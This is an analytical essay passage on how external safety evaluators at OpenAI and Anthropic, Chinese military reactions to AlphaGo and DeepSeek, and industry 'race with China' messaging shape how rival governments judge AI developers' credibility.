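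Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that OpenAI chose good assessors but did not keep Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access. For now, Anthropic has kept its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI has kept part of its own.

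The terms on which a company gives evaluators access affect how persuasive that access is as evidence that the company is careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a damaging report would set any company back 10 points and a reputation for openness is worth 4. With free access, evaluators would have a 10 percent chance of writing such a report about a careful company and a 60 percent chance of writing one about a careless company. The expected loss is 1 for the careful company and 6 for the careless one, so only the careful company lets them in. If restrictions halve the evaluators' chance of finding trouble, the careless company's expected loss falls to 3 and it lets them in too, so granting access no longer distinguishes the two. Competitors should therefore give more weight to what evaluators are allowed to do than to the announcement that they have access.

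Even with full access, a small team may not be able to audit an AI developer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that those banks get whole teams with decades of experience. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

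METR now works with both companies, which is unusual among rivals. If it used the same methods at each, its reports could show which had the more serious problems. Unequal access makes that comparison risky, because the more open company could look worse simply by letting METR see more.

### Publicity, lawsuits and market position

A company could do all of this without caring much about safety. Anthropic announced METR's access in the same month that it published its accounts for a share sale, when it had a strong reason to look responsible. A call for the whole industry to slow down could also benefit a company near the front, because companies behind it would have less chance to overtake.

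OpenAI had legal reasons to appear transparent. In November California sued it, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to accept assessors, though OpenAI said only that the work supported its commitments under the Accord. Altman had made his pledge two months before the suit, so the suit cannot explain why he made it, but it could have given OpenAI another reason to keep it.

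These motives weaken the announcements as evidence but don't make them worthless. Giving up the right to block a critical report would hurt a careless company, whatever its motive. A rival also doesn't need to believe that Amodei or Altman is sincere if an outsider can alert it when either company cuts corners.

### How the Chinese military read AlphaGo

Foreign officials who watch these companies are also trying to judge the government behind them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The next year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, in eastern China. Lawfare reports that Ke was shocked by moves he said no human would have played against another human.

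In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation, Xiao measures the effect of AlphaGo's release on the Chinese military using more than 11,000 of its publications. Xiao uses the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining other data series into one that closely matched the series of interest beforehand. A gap between the two after the event indicates its effect. Xiao finds that Chinese military writing on AI rose significantly after the release, and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China.

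The military researchers treated DeepMind's success as a sign of American power, as Patell and Guest also note. But DeepMind, though American-owned, is based in London, and a program that plays Go is not a weapon. The program's makers probably did not mean to send China's army a message.

Published articles may differ from secret assessments, and military researchers everywhere have a reason to stress foreign progress when they want funding. Xiao's finding is also about what China thought the United States could do, so it does not show that AlphaGo made American intentions look more hostile.

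Beijing can still reasonably connect American companies with American power. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest add that the government might later become more closely involved with AI companies, and that a rival could act on a belief in close ties even if that belief were wrong.

### How Washington reads Chinese companies

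American officials make similar inferences. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, used one Chinese company's product to judge a contest between countries and to defend a domestic policy. He said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed how competitive the AI race was and that President Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI.

There is better evidence of links between Chinese companies and the military. A Reuters review of patents, tenders and research papers, published in the Taipei Times (2025), found that China's army was exploring AI for military planning. In a November 2024 tender, the army sought robot dogs that could scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. Chinese state media had also shown armed robot dogs made by the company Unitree in military drills.

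Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* finds that Chinese military experts want to use DeepSeek's models throughout the army's command and intelligence systems. Much of this is still planned, which is easy to forget in a political debate. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so the army could use it without the company's help. The army's interest is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek's managers intend.

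A company's success can also provoke a foreign government. Another paper in Xiao's dissertation argues that states often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage. By the paper's account, Washington restricted chip technology because China was getting closer to making its own chips. Chinese military researchers have praised DeepSeek's models for running on less advanced Chinese chips. They meant this as good news about China's independence, but by Xiao's logic it could also encourage Washington to tighten its controls while they still had some effect.

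### Companies and the race story

American companies also influence what Washington believes about China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Their April 2026 paper is unpublished, but one of them summarises it in an article for Transformer.

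Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead.

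Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the related point that the race story helps American AI companies win support from governments.

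Some people who warn about China are sincere, as the Transformer article accepts. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same story. Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. So the whole story is hard to explain as one industry's lobbying plan.

Officials also had their own fears. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy thinking moved from preventing the misuse of AI in general, around 2021 and 2022, to stopping China from reaching artificial general intelligence first. There is strong evidence that companies promoted the idea of a race, but it is much harder to show that American policy would have been different if they hadn't.

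The race story also exaggerates how much China's published plans resemble American ambitions. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop it. A state-led race would require the government to gather the country's computing power into one large project, and it has not done so. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build artificial general intelligence, so American officials have some basis for seeing that ambition in China.

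### When a company contradicts its government

When a government wants to reassure a rival, its own companies may contradict it. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026, shortly before the first round of AI talks between Washington and Beijing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An official in Beijing could take this as a businessman's opinion or as a plainer statement of what Washington wanted.

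Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States is peaceful. Washington then offers an assurance that a peaceful government would give 90 percent of the time and a predatory one 60 percent of the time, which raises the estimate to 50 percent. Next, American companies call publicly for dominance. If Beijing expects them to do this half the time under a peaceful government and 80 percent of the time under a predatory one, its estimate falls to 38 percent, slightly below where it began. But if it thinks companies would say such things under any government, to win contracts or avoid regulation, the estimate stays at 50 percent. (These figures are invented too.)

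Beijing may therefore become less suspicious if it learns how American lobbying works, but that would not help much when the US government repeats the companies' language. Trump's 2025 AI plan opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant there said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, reported by Transformer, but it shows how a message aimed at American voters and companies could weaken the people in China most likely to favour restraint.

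CSET argues that a commitment is more credible when governments and companies send compatible messages. Their agreement should be more persuasive in a country where companies are free to disagree. Chinese companies have less room to contradict their government in public, so Washington learns less when they support Beijing's promises.

American companies and officials could also reassure Beijing by explaining more clearly how they decide a model is safe. TechCrunch's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) found in July that the US government revealed little about how it evaluates and approves advanced models. If Beijing trusts METR, an American nonprofit, METR's reports could fill part of this gap by helping it judge how carefully Anthropic builds its models. Beijing would still have to guess how the Pentagon might use those models.
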